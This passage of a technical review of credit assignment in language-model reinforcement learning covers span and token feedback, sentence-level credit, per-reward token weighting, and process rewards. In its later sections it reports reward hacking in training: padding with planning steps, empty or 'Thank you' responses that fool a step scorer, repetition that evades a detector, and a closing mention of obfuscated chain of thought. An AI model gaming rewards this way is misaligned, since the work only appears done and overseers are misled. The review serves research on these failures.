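| Spans, with nouns and verbs weighted more | 0.237 |
| Spans, with the first tokens weighted more | 0.253 |
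| One score for the whole response | 0.262 |
| Spans, with equal weights | 0.291 |

Token labels gave much worse results than a single score and barely improved on the model before reinforcement learning. The labeller had marked about 70% of tokens as positive or negative, including many function words that were neither good nor bad on their own, whereas the spans covered only about 30%. Giving more weight to some words inside a span also made the results worse, even though nouns and verbs seem to be where a summary is most likely to go wrong. An error such as leaving out a qualification belongs to the whole phrase, and a rule based on parts of speech can easily penalize the wrong word.

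Feedback has more influence on a token when it comes soon after it, because PPO usually discounts later rewards, often by about 5% per token. Wang and colleagues calculate that a reward 20 tokens before the end has 2.8 times as much influence on earlier tokens as the same reward at the end. For the same reason, wrong labels near a token do more harm than a wrong score further away.

Whether spans beat a single score also depended on the quality of the labels. On programming tests, the average pass rate was 62.5% with one score and 66.1% with spans, but only 59.2% when the labeller marked spans without first writing a critique. Wang and colleagues value precision above recall in their labels because a missed error only reduces the feedback, while a label with the wrong sign trains the model in the wrong direction. Unlikelihood loss on toxic sentences was also vulnerable to wrong labels.

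### Dividing one preference score

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns from people's choices between complete responses and gives each response one noisy score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue in *S2T-RLHF* (July 2026) that dividing this score among individual tokens can amplify the noise, because those people never judged single tokens. Their method divides the score among sentences first.

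It replaces each sentence with several alternatives and records how the score changes. A bargaining rule then gives larger shares to sentences with more influence, while making sure that none gets nothing. A small network next adjusts the credit of individual tokens within each sentence, but only within limits:

Aₜ = A · [(1 − λ) + λ · clip(wₜ / w̄)]

A is the advantage before this adjustment, wₜ is the token's weight and w̄ is the average weight. The clip function limits very high and very low ratios, and λ sets how much of the advantage depends on the token. If the network's output for a token is wrong, most of the error stays bounded.

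Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with the full method and with each half of it alone. Drift is how far the model's predictions moved from the original model's. The last column shows how much PPO's objective changed from one measurement to the next. "Early" means the first 1,000 steps, and "late" means steps 5,000 to 6,000.

| Unit of credit | Drift, early | Drift, late | Jumps in the objective, early |
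|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.0041 | 0.0052 | 0.0113 |
| Sentence | 0.0037 | 0.0062 | 0.0013 |
| Token | 0.0046 | 0.0090 | 0.0062 |
| Sentence, then token | 0.0042 | 0.0084 | 0.0010 |

Token credit alone produced the most drift, and the gap widened in stress tests with higher learning rates. In one run at a high learning rate, the training reward stayed below zero for long periods with two older methods that assign credit to tokens, but not with S2T-RLHF. The jumps are weaker evidence because their standard deviations (0.013 to 0.034) are larger than their averages.

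The quality of the finished models is weaker evidence that sentences are the best unit. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the full method to sentence credit alone by 54.5% to 35.4%, and to token credit alone by 48.6% to 41.6%, so token credit came closer. With a reward model as the judge, sentence credit came closer. The full method beat ordinary RLHF by 53.0% to 36.5% with the GPT-4o-mini judge, but it lost to the two older token methods on some other datasets, including to one of them on both toxicity sets. Each training step also took 81.5% longer than in ordinary RLHF, mainly because of the replaced sentences.

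Dividing a score more finely doesn't correct errors in it. If the reward model gives flattery high scores, S2T-RLHF will only identify the flattering sentences more efficiently. Chen and colleagues also expect sentence-level rewards to work less well for mathematics and code, since a program's correctness depends on how all its lines fit together.

### Several rewards on their own tokens

Token credit works better when the developer knows exactly what each reward checks. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studies tasks with several automatic checks. A database query, for example, might have to follow a set format, run without an error and return the right result. GRPO adds such rewards together before comparing responses. A variant called GDPO first puts each reward on a common scale. Both then give the total to every token.

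Their method, MRTPO, has the model process its own response again, once with the information behind all the checks in the prompt and once with the information for one check left out. For the check on the result, that information is a correct query. The method then measures how much the model's predictions differ at each token, written qₖ,ₜ for reward k and token t. A large difference suggests that the token is relevant to that reward. The weights and the final credit are:

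wₖ,ₜ = (1 − β) + β · qₖ,ₜ / q̄ₖ

Aₜ = Σₖ Aₖ · wₖ,ₜ

Here q̄ₖ is the average difference over the response. β was 0.5 in the main experiments, so half of every advantage still applied equally to all tokens. The weights average 1, so they don't change each reward's total, as in the toxicity example.

Suppose a query gets an advantage of +1.0 for having the right format, but an advantage of −0.6 for returning the wrong result because of one column name. Each of the two tokens below is five times as relevant as the average token to one reward and a fifth as relevant to the other. The figures leave out a final rescaling and a cap that applies when rewards concentrate on the same tokens.

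| Token | Weight for format | Weight for result | Credit if shared equally | Credit with MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format tag | 3.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 3.0 − 0.36 = +2.64 |
| Wrong column name | 0.6 | 3.0 | +0.4 | 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2 |

With equal sharing, training would make the wrong column name more likely because the response had a good format. MRTPO makes it less likely.

Zhai and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. MRTPO had the best average on every task, though often by a small margin. On database queries, average accuracy rose from 67.3% with GDPO to 68.6% with MRTPO in a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 71.6% to 73.2% in a 7-billion-parameter one. On a task that required calling software tools in a set format, the model trained with MRTPO used that format in 97% of test cases after ten training steps, compared with 2% with GDPO. By the end of training,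 the two methods were close.

An ablation gives good evidence that placing the weights on particular tokens caused the gain. Shuffling the same weights among the tokens of each response lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on queries to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO. Using one shared set of weights for all three rewards gave 72.6%, so most of the gain came from finding important tokens, and the rest from treating each reward separately.

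The researchers also conclude that the benefit grows with the number of rewards. For instructions with 5 to 13 separate constraints, the gains were 2.4 and 3.2 points on one benchmark of unfamiliar constraints, but averaged only 1.2 and 0.7 points across all the instruction benchmarks. Those averages are smaller than the gains for database queries, which had three rewards.

The main weakness of the token labels in *TEXT2GRAD* is that they rely on guessing which words are good. MRTPO avoids this by comparing against a reference query or an error message. It can't place a reward that has no such information, such as one for response length. Zhai and colleagues also warn that a more efficient method makes it easier to optimise a badly specified reward.

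### Outcome rewards and process rewards

In long solutions to maths problems, developers can also reward individual reasoning steps. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers obtain labels for training a model to score steps. People can check every step, which is accurate but expensive. Automatic methods use proof-checking software, or search through possible continuations to find where a solution first goes wrong. These methods produce far more labels, but errors in the checking carry over into the step scores.

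Step scores can locate the first mistake in a solution, whereas checking the final answer can only show that the solution is wrong. Step scores are also easier to exploit, because they come from a neural network's judgement rather than a comparison with a known answer.

### Why adding up step scores invites reward hacking

Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show the effect of this on a solution from training, in which the model set up a geometry problem with complex numbers and then made mistakes in solving it. A step-scoring model with 7 billion parameters produced the scores.

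| Step | Purpose | Step score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
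| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

When the step scores are summed, training strongly encourages the planning steps and discourages every solving step, even the fourth, which is correct. Each extra step with a positive score increases the sum, whether or not the solution needs it, so a model can raise its reward by planning at length and never attempting a solution. Cheng and colleagues observed this behaviour.

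Their remedy is to treat a solution as only as good as its worst step. Every step up to the worst one gets the lowest score as its credit, and later steps get 0. An extra step can never raise the minimum, so padding no longer pays. In practice they use a smooth version, which multiplies each step score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

When the constant T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. The remedy loses much of the precision of step scores. In the table, seven steps get the same credit, much as they would if the developer had marked the whole answer wrong.

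Training with the sum form collapsed by step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The minimum form reached 49.3%, about the same as outcome rewards alone (48.3%), and on one benchmark it matched them in about 30% as many steps.

Reward hacking still appeared later, around training step 270. The model began to write empty responses or phrases such as "Thank you", which the step scorer rated highly because its score for each step doesn't depend on whether anything follows. Taking the minimum doesn't help, because a response with no real steps has no bad step to lower its score.

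Using step scores for all the problems and also checking the final answers for 10% of them prevented this collapse and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that further gain came from one benchmark, where the score rose to 82.5% from 60.0% with either reward alone. The average over the other four rose by less than a point. But in a general-purpose model of the same size, the combination beat outcome rewards on four of the five benchmarks and tied on the fifth.

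### Step rewards that leave the best answer unchanged

Another approach keeps the sum but prevents step scores from changing which responses have the highest total. It builds on older work on reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to speed up learning. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, subtract the average step reward of a response from each of its steps:

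Fₜ′ = Fₜ − F̄

The adjusted step rewards of any response then add up to 0, so its total reward equals its outcome reward. Suppose a wrong answer has six steps with a reward of 1 each, and a right answer has two steps with rewards of +1 and −1. The outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Before the subtraction, the totals are 6 for the wrong answer and 1 for the right one. After it, they are 0 and 1.

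The toxicity rewards similarly always added up to the single reward, apart from a constant. In both cases, finer rewards affect learning only by changing where credit goes, so an algorithm that gave every token the total reward for its response would gain nothing from the adjusted step rewards. The guarantee applies only to the best possible policy, and badly placed credit can still slow a model's learning or leave it stuck before it reaches that policy.

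Forbes and colleagues measured how often raw step rewards favour the wrong response, using an existing dataset of about 84,000 scored solutions to 5,750 questions. They added each solution's step rewards to its outcome reward, then picked out the solution with the highest total for each question.

| Step rewards | Right answers with the highest total | Right answers below it | Wrong answers with the highest total | Wrong answers below it |
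|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Average subtracted | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

The 3.2% is about 2,700 solutions that had a wrong answer but the highest total for their question. Part of the 44.8% is harmless, because it includes right answers that ranked below another right answer with more good steps. The zeros in the second row follow from the mathematics. Forbes and colleagues did not train a model on the adjusted rewards, so the table shows that the incentive disappears, but not how much the step scores still help.

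Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, did train a model with a related adjustment. They averaged the step scores of each solution, with a penalty for scores that fluctuated, then compared each wrong solution only with other wrong solutions to the same problem. In one example, the model had to find the largest value of an expression and assumed without justification that all four variables were equal. The argument was fluent but the answer was wrong, and the solution scored 0.736. The average for wrong solutions to that problem was 0.643, so the adjusted bonus was 0.093.

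With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. Training on outcomes alone, with twice as many sampled solutions, reached 69.7%. The protection fails when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong, because the outcome reward can't distinguish them and the fluent solution's bonus of 0.093 is enough to make the model more likely to produce it.

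### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Outcome rewards have the opposite weakness. If the final answer is right, every step before it gets positive credit, even a step that doesn't follow from the previous one. A proof with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a valid proof.

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems when it derives the answer carefully, and 60% when it works out a few small cases and guesses the pattern. An outcome reward makes guessing more common because it favours the method that reaches the right answer more often. Accuracy rises during training, so the usual measurements won't detect the flaw, which may appear only later, on problems where the guessed pattern doesn't hold.

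The adjustment by Forbes and colleagues can't correct this, since it gives every right answer the same total reward, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues leave the step scores of right answers unadjusted, so a well-argued right answer can still earn more than a badly argued one, but only if the step scorer can distinguish them.

Cheng and colleagues saw a related failure in a run that combined answer checks with double-weighted step scores. At training step 361, the check marked some long and highly repetitive responses as correct because they happened to end in the right answer. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. Giving such responses a reward of 0 did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed. The fault was repetition rather than bad logic, but the mechanism was the same, since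 the step scorer had never learned to penalise repetition and the answer check covered only the final answer.

A penalty computed only on the answer can also change the reasoning before it, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*.
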